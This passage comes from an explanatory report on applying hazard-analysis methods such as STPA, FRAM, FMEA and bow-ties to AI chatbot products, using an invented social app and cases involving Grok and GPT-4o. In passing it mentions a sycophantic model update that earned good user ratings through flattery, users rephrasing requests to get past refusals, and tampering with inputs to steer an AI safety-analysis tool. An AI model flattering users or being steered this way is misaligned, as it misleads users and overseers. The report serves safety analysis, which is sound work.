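Real inputs would be uncertain, and their errors can multiply too. If each of the five rates in the table could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 32, though a factor of about five is more realistic if the errors are independent. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. They also doubt that the methods engineers use for power grids apply neatly to AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and retraining can change its behaviour.

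That objection applies most strongly to the model itself. A company can count its reminders, readers and misclassified accounts. Comparisons are also more reliable than totals, because some errors cancel out. If the true chance of harm per reader is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the changes still multiply harm by 36.

### What climate research adds

The formula treats all the gaps as open at the same time and in the same place. Climate researchers account for timing and location more carefully because many floods and crop failures come from combinations of events. *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes preconditioned, multivariate, temporally compounding and spatially compounding events. The weather examples that follow come from the group's slides, *A typology of compound climate and weather events* (2020).

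In a preconditioned event, an existing condition makes a later hazard worse, as when heavy rain falls on snow and causes a flood. A label that wrongly marks a teenager as an adult works the same way. It may cause no harm for months, until the teenager has a crisis and needs the protections it turned off. A test that creates a new account for every conversation could miss this gap.

In a multivariate event, several drivers or hazards lead to one impact. A single storm can bring heavy rain to a river basin and a surge of seawater to the coast, and both flood the same town. In Grok's case, the content failure and the public reply happened together. The storm itself is more like a common cause, such as a classifier that fails in the filter and the feed check at once.

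In temporal compounding, one hazard follows another. Repeated heavy rain can raise a lake until it floods, even if no single downpour would have been enough. Similarly, long conversations and daily reminders can gradually harm a user who is already unwell, through a series of replies that would each look mild to a reviewer.

Spatial compounding happens when hazards in several connected places add up. For example, El Niño can cause droughts in North America, Brazil and South Africa at the same time, and maize harvests then fail in all three. In an AI product, the places are user accounts. A flawed update can reach every user within a day or two, as a GPT-4o update did in April 2025. If it causes dangerous conversations in many accounts at once, human reviewers who can handle the usual number may fall behind on all of them.

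Zscheischler and colleagues accept that some events fit more than one type, as the case of the fifteen-year-old with the meal plan does. The wrong label was already there, the plan appeared in public as soon as the bot wrote it, and the reminder came the next morning. The types are most useful as a checklist, because a team that tests single replies on new accounts will see few preconditioned or temporal combinations.

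The analogy with weather fails in an important way because users, unlike rain, can look for weak points. After a refusal, a user may try different words, open a second account or copy a request that worked for someone else. The number of hazards therefore depends on the gaps, so it is risky to use statistical methods designed for weather. Climate researchers also have decades of records, while a company may replace its model every few months. However, a company can remove the cause of a problem by withdrawing a bad update, which climate researchers can't do.

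### When gaps do not compound

One part of a product can make a gap in another part irrelevant. If the bot refuses every request for a diet, the feed has no diet plans to spread, so how widely it spreads the bot's replies doesn't matter for this harm. A very bad gap can also hide a smaller one, as Grok's poor Kids Mode hid the gap in its age checks. A hidden gap can start to matter when the other part changes, so a company that loosens the diet rules should review the feed again.

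Gaps can also affect the same people. Suppose 5% of teenagers can reach a chatbot's adult version through a website that doesn't ask their age, and 5% through an app that accepts any birth date. The total is 10% if these are different teenagers, but only 5% if the same determined teenagers use whichever route is open.

Overlap between gaps increases harm if a teenager is harmed only when every safeguard fails, because the teenagers who slip past one safeguard also slip past the next. It reduces harm if any one gap is enough, because the second gap exposes few teenagers who weren't already exposed.

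But overlapping gaps are harder to repair. Suppose the harm rate is 1 per 1,000 with both routes closed and 3 per 1,000 with either or both open. The additive contrast is 3 − 3 − 3 + 1, or −2, so the gaps together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Adding an age check to the website alone leaves the rate at 3, and so does fixing the app alone. A company that tried each repair separately would conclude that neither works, even though making both would prevent two-thirds of the harm.

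## STPA, which looks for unsafe interactions in a control diagram

A company can calculate how gaps combine only after someone has thought of the combination. In the invented social app with the diet-advice chatbot, nobody will estimate how often the feed shows strict diets to fourteen-year-olds if the feed team and the content team each assume the other has dealt with the problem. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such combinations on paper, ideally before anyone builds the product. They draw a diagram of which people and programs control which parts of the system, then ask when each instruction in the diagram would be dangerous.

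### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, makes the classic case that accidents can come from interactions. One of his main examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments seemed to show too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling.

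Perrow thought two properties made such accidents likely. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in. He concluded that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

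AI products have many complex interactions, but their coupling varies. Grok's public image replies were tightly coupled because Grok published each image immediately after generating it, so nobody had a chance to intervene. A wrong age label is much more loosely coupled. It may do no harm for weeks, which gives a company time to correct it if someone is checking for errors.

Perrow's accidents start with several small failures that interact. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that an accident can happen without any failure. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case in Washington State, where a car rental company installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the device and the ferries both worked as designed, but the ferries' motion disabled the cars, which were stuck on board until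 enough tow trucks arrived.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was similar. Sensors on its legs signalled touchdown so that the software could shut down the engines. Unfolding the legs also produced a brief false signal. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

In Leveson's theory, such accidents happen because nothing in the system enforces a limit that safety depends on, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. This is more hopeful than Perrow's view, because designers can add a missing control once they know about it. It may be too hopeful for systems whose dangerous interactions nobody can foresee.

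### What a part-by-part review finds

In the older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system one component or step at a time and lists the ways each could go wrong, with their causes and effects. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. Failures with the highest products get attention first. In the invented app, "the age estimator mistakes a teenager for an adult" might score 7, 4 and 6, for a product of 168.

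The feed would have entries too, such as "the feed stops updating". It probably wouldn't have an entry for promoting an approved post that a lot of people are reading, because the feed is designed to do that. The age estimator's severity rating of 7 also depends on what the adult version allows, so it goes out of date when the content team loosens the diet rules.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA is the wrong tool for AI. It suits hardware, whose parts fail randomly, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and keep happening until someone changes it.

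FMEA does better in a side-by-side comparison. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) used both FMEA and STPA on a product that turns text into images. They looked at how engineers filter the training data, how the model fits into the product and how a filmmaker would use it. For the training data, each method revealed 22 possible problems. Both showed, for example, that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words that particular social groups use.

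Only STPA revealed problems between teams, of the kind that appear when every team relies on the next. The responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. In the finished product, the product team adjusted the image model without seeing what the output filter had blocked.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is only a demonstration. The same person led all the analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to another, and equal counts don't mean the problems were equally important. But the comparison suggests that a company could use FMEA within each team and STPA across teams.

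### Losses, hazards and the control diagram

STPA has four steps. In the first, stakeholders agree on the losses they want to prevent. For the invented app, two such losses are someone suffering physical or psychological injury (L1) and adults losing access to advice they are entitled to (L2). Without L2, the analysis could lead to a chatbot that refuses everything.

The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses:

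- **H1:** The product gives a minor advice that its rules allow only for adults (L1).
- **H2:** The product shows such advice to minors who didn't ask for it (L1).
- **H3:** The product urges someone to continue something that endangers them (L1).
- **H4:** The product withholds from adults advice that its rules allow them (L2).

The list of hazards omits "the age check fails" because, as Leveson and Thomas warn, naming a component at this stage narrows the search too early. An analyst who started from a failed age check would miss the cases where the check is right and a child still sees the diet plan. Each hazard can also be reversed to give a requirement, so H2 becomes "the product must not show minors adult-only advice that they didn't ask for".

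The second step is to draw the control diagram, which shows each controller and what it controls. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. It gives instructions to whatever it controls and gets feedback from it. It also needs a process model, which is its information about the current state of what it controls. A thermostat, for example, switches on the boiler when its sensor reads below the set temperature. If someone has mounted the sensor above a radiator, the thermostat will have the wrong information about the room, and the room will stay cold even if the thermostat works perfectly.

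In the diagram, instructions point down and feedback points up. The app's safety team is at the top, since it sets the rules for the other controllers.

| Controller | What it controls | Instructions it can give | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | The rules for all the other controllers | Change a rule, correct an age label, remove a post | User reports, weekly totals |
| Account service | The settings on each account | Apply teen settings, apply adult settings | Stated birth date, hours of use, accounts followed |
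| Chatbot and its filter | The reply | Answer, refuse, refer the user to help | The message, the thread, the age label |
| Feed | Who sees the reply | Promote, hold back | Clicks, time spent on the post, whether the filter approved it |
| Reminder service | When the app invites the user back | Send a reminder, hold it | Days since the last visit, reminders opened |

Leveson and Thomas say that simply drawing the diagram can make some flaws "painfully obvious", as it does here. The chatbot may learn a user's real age from the conversation, but it cannot pass it to the account service. The reminder service has no information about what was in the conversations it invites users to resume.

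An arrow in the diagram means only that an instruction can be sent. The instruction may still fail to arrive or take effect, and the last step deals with those cases.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analysts look for *unsafe control actions*, which are instructions, given or omitted, that create a hazard in some context. A controller can create a hazard in four ways: failing to give an instruction that safety requires, giving a dangerous one, giving one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continuing one for too long or stopping it too soon.

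| Instruction | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account service applies teen settings | To a minor's account (H1) | To an adult's account (H4) | A week after the minor starts asking about diets (H1) | Ends before the user turns 18 (H1) |
| Feed promotes a chatbot reply | No hazard found | When the reply is a strict diet and the readers include minors (H2) | Before the filter has checked the reply (H2) | Continues after the safety team has banned such replies (H2) |
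| Reminder service sends daily reminders | No hazard found | When the user is on a dangerous diet (H3) | No further hazard found | Continues after the user mentions fainting (H3) |

The context matters most because it determines whether an instruction is safe. Promoting a reply, for example, is harmless for a pancake recipe but dangerous for a strict diet. The context can include the state of any other part of the product, so a single entry can describe a combination of gaps.

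Leveson and Thomas don't let analysts drop an entry because another safeguard should catch the problem. Analysts must assume that the other safeguard may be missing, inadequate or unsuited to the situation. Under this rule, the feed team couldn't cross out its second entry by pointing to the content team's filter. STPA still allows layered defences, but analysts must state what each layer has to do by itself.

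### Two loss scenarios

The last step is to work out why an unsafe control action might happen. Leveson and Thomas want full scenarios instead of lists of causes such as "sensor failure", because a list makes it easy to overlook how causes interact.

In the first entry in the table, the account service doesn't apply teen settings to a minor's account. The fifteen-year-old gave a false birth year and follows mostly adult fitness accounts, so the account service records the user as an adult. The teenager tells the chatbot about a comment that a teacher made in a Year 10 sports lesson. The chatbot gives a quite sensible answer that mentions school, but no message goes to the account service, which still has the user recorded as an adult and correctly leaves the adult settings on. When the teenager then asks for a diet, the chatbot receives the label "adult", follows the rules for adults and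 supplies the strict meal plan. In the tests of ChatGPT for Teens, the accounts registered as 19 stayed out of teen mode in much the same way.

Adding the missing message would not be enough. The account service might receive it and still give priority to the stated birth date. Or it might change the label correctly, but the change might not reach the reminder service. For example, the account service might send a nightly list of only the labels that have changed since the night before. If the list with the teenager's new label doesn't arrive, the next list won't include it, and the reminder service will have the wrong label indefinitely.

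The analysts can turn these findings into requirements. When a user appears to be under 18, the chatbot must tell the account service before it sends another reply. The account service must apply teen settings while it checks and give adults a quick way to get them removed (H4). Every part that uses the label must confirm that it has the new label.

In the second scenario, the feed promotes a strict diet to minors, but this time the age label is correct. A healthy thirty-year-old asks for the plan, and the filter approves the reply because its rules allow it for adults. However, the approval it passes to the feed doesn't specify that the reply is only for adults, and the feed treats every approved reply as suitable for all users. A few of the thirty-year-old's followers are teenagers who spend a long time on the post, some because it worries them. The feed counts that time as interest and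 promotes the post to other people who linger on dieting posts, including more teenagers.

Every part worked as its team had designed it. A perfect age check would have made no difference, and neither would testing the filter, which correctly applied its team's criteria. The fix is for each approval to specify an audience, and for the feed to show a reply only to adults if the audience is missing. Both parts would need only a small change, but neither team would have a reason to make its change alone.

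### What the method has found at Google

Google has used STPA since 2020 and has published more about applying it to software than most companies. In its pilot, two engineers worked part-time for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), citing Google's account, reports that they found defects that "would likely have prevented at least 4 other major incidents" if Google had done the analysis before building the system. (The quotation presumably means that fixing the defects would have prevented the incidents.) This is a good return on little work, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and the engineers may have known about the incidents.

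Google's *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX, describes a 2021 outage that shows the kind of problem STPA looks for. A program reduced the computing resources reserved for a service if the service wasn't using them. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it scheduled a large cut. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that somebody could object, but no one was notified, so the delay failed to prevent a major outage.

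Engineers had paid much more attention to the rule for making cuts than to the figures it relied on. Google has found this pattern repeatedly, and it seems likely in AI products too. For example, a company may spend months improving how its chatbot responds to a known minor but hardly any time on how it detects that a user is a minor.

In the most convincing case, Google used STPA before building anything. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a planned system for marking closed roads on Google Maps. It would compare the newest list of closures with the previous list and add whatever was new. If an attempt to add a closure failed, the system would never try again, because the next comparison would find no difference between the lists. Drivers following the map could then end up on a road closed for a parade. A temporary failure would be enough to cause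 this, because the design assumed that every closure on the previous list was already on the map.

The developers had already reviewed and approved this design. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein recalls that the analysis uncovered three gaps in the first hour and a half. Five engineers spent about 27 hours in total finding seven design flaws and fixing them in the design document.

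According to the USENIX article, later analyses that each took a few engineer-weeks have found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems. All these figures come from people who promote the method at Google. The figures don't show how many of the scenarios mattered, or what the same engineers would have found in an ordinary review of the same length. Leveson and Thomas go further and claim that STPA found everything the older methods did, and more, in every comparison. They developed the method, so independent comparisons would be better evidence.

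### Applications to AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three different AI systems. One is a simple statistical model that warns doctors about infections in premature babies. Another adjusts insulin doses without a person approving each one, and the third generates pictures for film storyboards. STPA's steps worked for all three, but needed adapting to systems that are opaque or act on their own. The analysts could also detect hazards that came from an accumulation of separate issues, which a company worried about compounding safety gaps needs to do.

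STPA can be useful for everyday chatbots too. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analysed an assistant that recommends hiking trails, using a language model to do much of the listing. One hazard was that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions, which they said they wouldn't have thought of without a systematic analysis.

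Analysts have also applied STPA to AI tools that carry out safety analyses. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) lists hazards such as a tool emailing its report while errors remain unresolved. It also mentions that someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. An AI company that automated its safety reviews would have to include the reviewing tool in the company's control diagram.

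These applications show that analysts can use STPA on AI and come up with plausible problems. That is weaker evidence than the road-closure case, in which engineers changed the design. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that a control diagram shows which instructions a change affects more clearly than written descriptions or a team's unwritten knowledge. This advantage should matter for products that change often.

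### Probabilities, long lists and the people doing the analysis

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people don't fail at random, and that early estimates can lead engineers to dismiss real hazards. In their example, the maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

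A company still has to decide what to fix first. Google ranks scenarios mainly by how little they cost to prevent, and also by how many ways they can happen. Cost is a sensible criterion, but the number of ways depends partly on how finely the analysts divided them up. An AI company could do better by using STPA to find the scenarios and then counting what it can. For example, it already has the data to work out how many minors read chatbot replies intended for adults. It also doesn't need to estimate a probability to justify a repair as simple as making the filter's approval specify an audience.

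Long lists are a bigger practical problem. Hong and colleagues started with 20 possible stakeholder groups for the trail assistant and ended up with 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. With a language model's help, they merged these into 50 hazards, then designed controls for only three. Leveson and Thomas recommend at most about seven to ten hazards, which analysts can divide further if needed. Using the language model kept the cost of the list under two dollars, but someone still had to decide what was important.

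Google deals with the problem by stopping early. Klein says his colleagues usually complete only about 20% of an analysis, because they have found so much by then. This is reasonable for a team looking for things to fix, but not for a company presenting the analysis as evidence that its product is safe. Even a finished analysis wouldn't prove that. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete, but this means only that there is no fifth kind, and analysts may still miss examples of the four.

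How much analysts miss depends on who they are. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019), which used STPA on self-driving cars, describes the search for causes as the most difficult and repetitive part. The team brainstormed until nobody could think of any more causes. Google has had trouble training people to use STPA. About half of those who registered for its three-day workshop turned up, and most of the people who took part didn't go on to analyse their own systems, according to Holthaus in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*.

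The diagram reduces this dependence somewhat, because other people can point out what is missing. Leveson and Thomas also say that mistakes about who controls whom seldom affect the results much, since analysts usually find the same problem in a later step. But later steps won't reveal a part missing from the diagram. If the chatbot team did the analysis and left out the feed, it would never consider the thirty-year-old's diet plan. A company could have two groups draw the diagram separately, one including people from every team, and compare the results before going further.

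### When the controller is a trained model

In STPA, analysts ask why each controller gives the instructions it does. A chatbot seems to pose a serious problem for this method because it learned its behaviour in training, so nobody can read its rules the way an analyst can read the rule that an ordinary account service follows.

STPA has always included people, whose rules nobody can read either. An analyst doesn't need a theory of a pilot's brain to notice that the pilot lacks a warning light. Similarly, an analyst can assume that the chatbot will sometimes answer when it should refuse, then ask what information it lacked and what else would limit the harm. Hong and colleagues treat the model in their example as an unreliable component for this reason. Both scenarios above would apply to almost any model, since they depend on the messages passed between the parts.

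This reply is less convincing when the model itself changes. The diagram of ChatGPT could have been identical before and after the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Analysts can also add "after 60 replies" to the context of an unsafe control action, but they need experiments to learn that safety gets worse in long conversations.

Drawing the training process as a control loop would help with some of this. For GPT-4o, the training team was the controller, and users' ratings were part of its feedback. An analyst who asked how a bad model could get good ratings might well have thought of flattery. The diagram would also have revealed the missing launch test, though not how sycophantic the model was.

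### FRAM and ordinary variation

Some combinations don't involve any instruction that an analyst would mark as unsafe. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, to look for these. The analyst starts with how people normally get work done, then examines how everyday differences in timing, quality and effort could add up.

FRAM divides a system into functions, which are things that people or machines do, and describes six aspects of each. Suppose the invented app has human reviewers who read conversations that software has flagged as dangerous. For the function "review a flagged conversation", the input is the flag and the output is a decision about whether to alert a parent. The reviewers are a resource, and their guidelines are a control. A precondition is that the parent has linked an account, and the time aspect is how soon an alert has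 to go out. The output of one function can be the input, resource or control of another, so the analyst connects the functions and looks at how variation in one affects the others.

On a normal day, the software flags 200 conversations, and five reviewers can each read 50. Then the growth team starts a campaign that gets people to talk to the chatbot more, and flags rise by 20% to 240 a day. One reviewer is on holiday that week, so the other four can read only 200. The backlog grows by 40 conversations a day, and after five days it equals a full day's work. The reviewers start reading faster. They miss more of the conversations in which the danger becomes clear only near the end, and some alerts go out a day late.

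A busy week, a holiday and some hurried reading are all ordinary. STPA could find parts of this problem, such as an alert that arrives too late. But an analyst filling in its table wouldn't naturally think of the holiday or the campaign, and the reviewers' habit of reading faster might not appear in any document. FRAM fits better where safety depends on people adjusting to circumstances, as it does with reviewers, moderators and support staff. It can also show why things usually go well, so that a company doesn't remove the slack that makes this possible.

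STPA is better for designing a product that doesn't exist yet, because FRAM requires knowing how the work is done in practice. STPA also leads more directly to requirements that engineers can implement. A FRAM analyst may conclude that the review team is vulnerable to a busy week but be unable to say exactly how many reviewers are enough. Neither STPA nor the basic form of FRAM provides probabilities.

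Hollnagel, who created FRAM, contrasts "Safety-I", which he says is how engineers now prevent accidents, with "Safety-II", his own approach to making systems resilient. Leveson, who created STPA, objects in *Safety III* (2020) that his account of current practice bears little or no resemblance to what engineers do. A company can use both methods without settling this disagreement. It could apply STPA to the accounts, chatbot, feed and reminders while designing them, then use FRAM on the review team once it has been working for a few months.

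## Bow-tie analysis, which follows one event through its safeguards

An STPA table can list dozens of instructions that might endanger a child, but it doesn't show how many safeguards would have to fail before a child was in danger. Bow-tie analysis examines one unwanted event in more depth. The analyst draws the event's possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right, then places each safeguard, called a barrier, on the path it should block.

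### Slices of cheese

People often picture layers of protection the way the psychologist James Reason did in *Human error* (2000), an article for doctors. He drew each barrier as a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

AHRQ's *Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, applies the model to surgery on the wrong part of the body. One slice is a convention for marking left and right on scans, another is a rule that the surgeon signs the correct spot when first meeting the patient, and a third is a check of that spot in the operating room. A single mistake can get past all three. If someone marks the scan the wrong way round, the surgeon may sign the wrong side and the last check may confirm it.

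The Swiss cheese picture does not show this, as its critics have said for years. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), Perneger describes the holes as opening and closing at random. Leveson objects that the picture assumes the barriers are independent and ignores every cause of an accident except the lack of barriers to stop it. Chance also explains failures poorly when users can search for the holes.

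Other critics say the picture is too vague to use. Perneger showed it to health professionals who said they were comfortable with it, but only about half knew what the arrow through the holes meant. Most understood that closing a hole makes a system safer, but few thought of adding another slice (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020, *Good and bad reasons*).

Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason's model against its critics. In 1987 the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a napkin, and Reason added the holes. Reason then redrew the model several times. A 1993 version had an arrow running directly from managers' decisions to the barriers, which could explain why several barriers weaken together. Critics discuss only the famous version, which left that arrow out. Reason said the model "was never intended to be a scientific model on that level". That is a fair defence of a teaching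 aid, but a company that wants to know how well its barriers protect people needs a diagram that shows how managers' decisions affect those barriers.

### Two trees joined at one event

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a bow-tie as a combination of two older diagrams. The left half is a fault tree, in which the analyst works backwards from the unwanted event, joining causes with AND where the event needs all of them and with OR where any one is enough. The right half is an event tree, which runs forwards from the same event and splits at each barrier into a branch where the barrier works and a branch where it fails.

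Fault trees help in studying how gaps compound because they can be used to find *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event. For example, if two particular failures are together enough to get past all ten of a product's barriers, they form a minimal cut set. A company can then work on the smallest and most likely sets first.

Many bow-ties leave out the AND and OR gates and show only a row of barriers. More careful versions add *escalation factors*, which are conditions that make a barrier fail or work less well.

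### A bow-tie for one event

Suppose the hypothetical social app now lets adults ask its chatbot for sexual stories in private chats. A share button lets users post any chat to the feed. The company wants a bow-tie analysis of the event "a minor receives sexual content from the chatbot".

The event in the middle should be the moment when the company loses control of the hazard. "The age check fails" would be too early, because a teenager with the wrong label may never ask for such a story, and by the time "a child is traumatised", the company could do little.

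The analysts start with the causes. A teenager might ask for a sexual story outright. An innocent roleplay might turn sexual over a long conversation, as happened with Grok's companion for teenagers. Or a child might borrow a parent's phone, where the account is correctly identified as an adult's.

Four preventive barriers stand between these causes and the event. The account service labels the user as a minor or an adult. If the label is "minor", the model follows teen rules that forbid sexual content, and a strict teen filter checks what it writes. The fourth barrier is a conversation check, a separate program that searches the chat for signs that the user is a child, such as a mention of a school year. It can block a sexual reply whatever the label is.

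On the right, the analysts consider what could happen to the teenager next. The story might upset them. The teenager or a friend might share it, and classmates might read it and find out who asked for it. The app might send a reminder the next day, "Your story isn't finished!", which brings the teenager back for more.

Four mitigating barriers could limit this damage. The feed shows sexual posts only to adult accounts. The reminder service doesn't send minors reminders about sexual chats. A parent with a linked account gets an alert. A moderator can remove a shared story if someone reports it.

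Finally, the analysts add what could weaken each barrier and mark the ones that rely on the account label.

| Barrier | What could weaken it | Does it need a correct age label? |
|---|---|---|
| Age label | A false birth year, a borrowed phone | It is the label |
| Teen rules | A long conversation, indirect wording | Yes |
| Teen filter | Slang, a story spread over many messages | Yes |
| Conversation check | A teenager who avoids mentioning school | No |
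| Feed's adults-only limit | Classmates who also have adult accounts | Yes, the readers' labels |
| Reminder block | A label change that hasn't arrived | Yes |
| Parental alert | No linked account, or one linked that day | Yes |
| Removal after a report | A backlog, or nobody reporting it | No |

Five of the eight barriers, on both sides of the event, need a correct age label. An ordinary bow-tie could easily hide this, because the analyst would write "false birth year" beside the age label and list different weaknesses for the other barriers. The diagram would then show four separate barriers before the event, although a teenager with an adult label has to get past only one of them.

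### How the hidden dependence changes the numbers

These illustrative figures cover only the first cause, a teenager asking outright. Suppose teenagers make 1,000 such requests, and the account label is wrong for 10% of them. On accounts with the right label, the teen rules fail 10% of the time, and the filter misses 40% of what gets past the rules. The conversation check fails 25% of the time, whether or not the label is right.

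An analyst who saw four separate barriers would multiply the four failure rates:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.001, or 1 event per 1,000 requests.

To get the right answer, the analyst has to treat the two kinds of account separately:

- **Wrong label:** 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, because only the conversation check is working.
- **Right label:** 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.009, because the other three barriers can still all fail.

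The total is 0.034, or 34 events per 1,000 requests. The diagram with four separate barriers therefore makes the product look 34 times as safe as it is, even though all four teams reported their failure rates correctly.

The minimal cut sets explain the difference. There are two, and either is enough to cause the event. In one, the label is wrong and the conversation check fails. In the other, the teen rules, the filter and the conversation check all fail. With four separate barriers, there would be only one set, containing all four failures.

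The same mistake also switches off the barriers on the right side of the bow-tie, which should help after the event. Mislabelled teenagers make only 10% of the requests but account for 25 of the 34 events, so these barriers are off in about three-quarters of the cases where they are needed.

Suppose the app would remind every user about an unfinished story unless a block stopped it, and the block fails 10% of the time on correctly labelled accounts. All 25 mislabelled teenagers would get a reminder, and so would about 1 of the other 9, so the app would invite about 26 teenagers back to a sexual story. That is roughly 260 times what someone using the simple diagram would expect, which is a tenth of 1 event, or 0.1 reminders per 1,000 requests.

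Tests on correctly labelled teen accounts wouldn't reveal this error, so the company would have to send the same requests from accounts with false birth dates.

### Which barrier to repair first

The teen filter looks like the obvious barrier to fix because it fails 40% of the time. To check whether it is, an analyst can use *Birnbaum importance*, a measure that the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in the late 1960s. It is the chance of the event if a barrier always fails, minus the chance if it always works:

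importance = P(event, if the barrier fails) − P(event, if the barrier works).

If the age label were always wrong, only the conversation check would protect anyone, and 250 of the 1,000 requests would succeed. If the label were always right, the event would require three failures, which have a combined probability of 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.01, so 10 requests would succeed. The label's importance is therefore 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24.

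| Barrier | Failure rate | Events per 1,000 requests if it always fails | Events per 1,000 requests if it always works | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age label | 10% | 250 | 10 | 0.24 |
| Conversation check | 25% | 136 | 0 | 0.136 |
| Teen rules | 10% | 115 | 25 | 0.09 |
| Teen filter | 40% | 47.5 | 25 | 0.0225 |

The last barrier, the teen filter, is the weakest. Even a perfect filter would only reduce the number of events from 34 to 25, because it does nothing on accounts with the wrong label. Halving the label's error rate to 5% would reduce the number to 22. The company would therefore gain more from modestly improving a fairly good barrier than from completely fixing its worst one.

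Birnbaum importance shows how many events each percentage point of improvement in a barrier would prevent. Taking five points off the label's error rate prevents 12 events per 1,000 requests, while taking five points off the filter's prevents about 1. But the label's error rate can fall by only ten points, while the conversation check's failure rate can fall by 25. Halving the conversation check's failure rate would leave 17 events, fewer than halving the label's error rate would. The company should multiply each barrier's importance by the improvement it can realistically make, then compare the costs.

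The measure is also biased against weak barriers. When barriers are independent and the event needs all of them to fail, the weakest one always gets the lowest importance, because the others stop most of what it misses. Yet halving any barrier's failure rate would halve the number of events, so a low score is not enough reason to leave a weak barrier as it is.

A better repair may be to stop the filter from depending on the age label. The company could turn on the existing teen filter, with all its faults, for everyone who hasn't proved their age with an ID. Mislabelled teenagers would then have to get past the filter as well as the conversation check. If the filter works as well on their accounts, and none of them has a convincing ID, the number of events falls to 19. A filter that misses 40% but covers everyone is better here than a perfect one that needs the right label. But adults would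 have to show an ID to get their stories, which some will reasonably resent.

### Barriers that depend on conditions

Conditions other than the account label can also affect a barrier. In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) built a bow-tie for a self-driving car, with probabilities that change as the car drives. For example, the automatic emergency brake becomes less likely to work as rain gets heavier, and it can't work if the radar has failed. In 600 simulated runs, the estimated risk correlated strongly with collisions. Each update took about 0.3 milliseconds, not counting the time the car's monitors needed, so a car could use the estimates to decide when to slow down.

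Hartsell and colleagues' formula multiplies the barriers' failure rates under a given set of conditions and assumes that no two barriers share a way of failing. Unlike in the simple diagram, this assumption is reasonable if the conditions include everything the barriers share. The chatbot calculation worked the same way, with the label as the condition.

It still left out the likely connection that teenagers who lie about their age may also know not to mention school. Suppose the conversation check fails 50% of the time for them and about 22% for other teenagers, which still gives 25% overall. The number of events then rises from 34 to 58 per 1,000 requests. The company could discover this only by measuring the conversation check separately on accounts with the wrong label.

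A product team could also include other conditions, such as the length of the conversation, but each one requires more test data. Hartsell and colleagues limited this work by measuring how each barrier responded to one condition at a time, then combining the results. This avoids many tests but could miss a barrier that fails only when two conditions occur together, such as slang in a long conversation.

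### Bow-ties in AI companies

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) argued that AI companies needed to improve their risk management drastically, and reviewed ten methods from other industries. They recommended bow-ties, and recommended STPA slightly less strongly because it was more complicated. One of their examples was users getting around a model's usage limits. The causes included opening several accounts and stealing other people's access keys. The barriers included authentication before the event and automated alerts after it.

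They also warned that a bow-tie ignores interactions between causes, consequences and barriers. This is true of simple bow-ties, though marking shared conditions helps. It is harder to answer their other warning, that drawing a bow-tie often records what people already know instead of producing new knowledge. In the invented app, somebody had to know that the reminder service uses the age label before they could add it to the diagram.

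Three years later, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, all from different product teams, for *The Perils of Agency*. The developers worked on AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over several steps. Each developer drew a bow-tie for one risk in their own product that their team had tried to reduce, filling in its causes, its consequences and the barriers on both sides.

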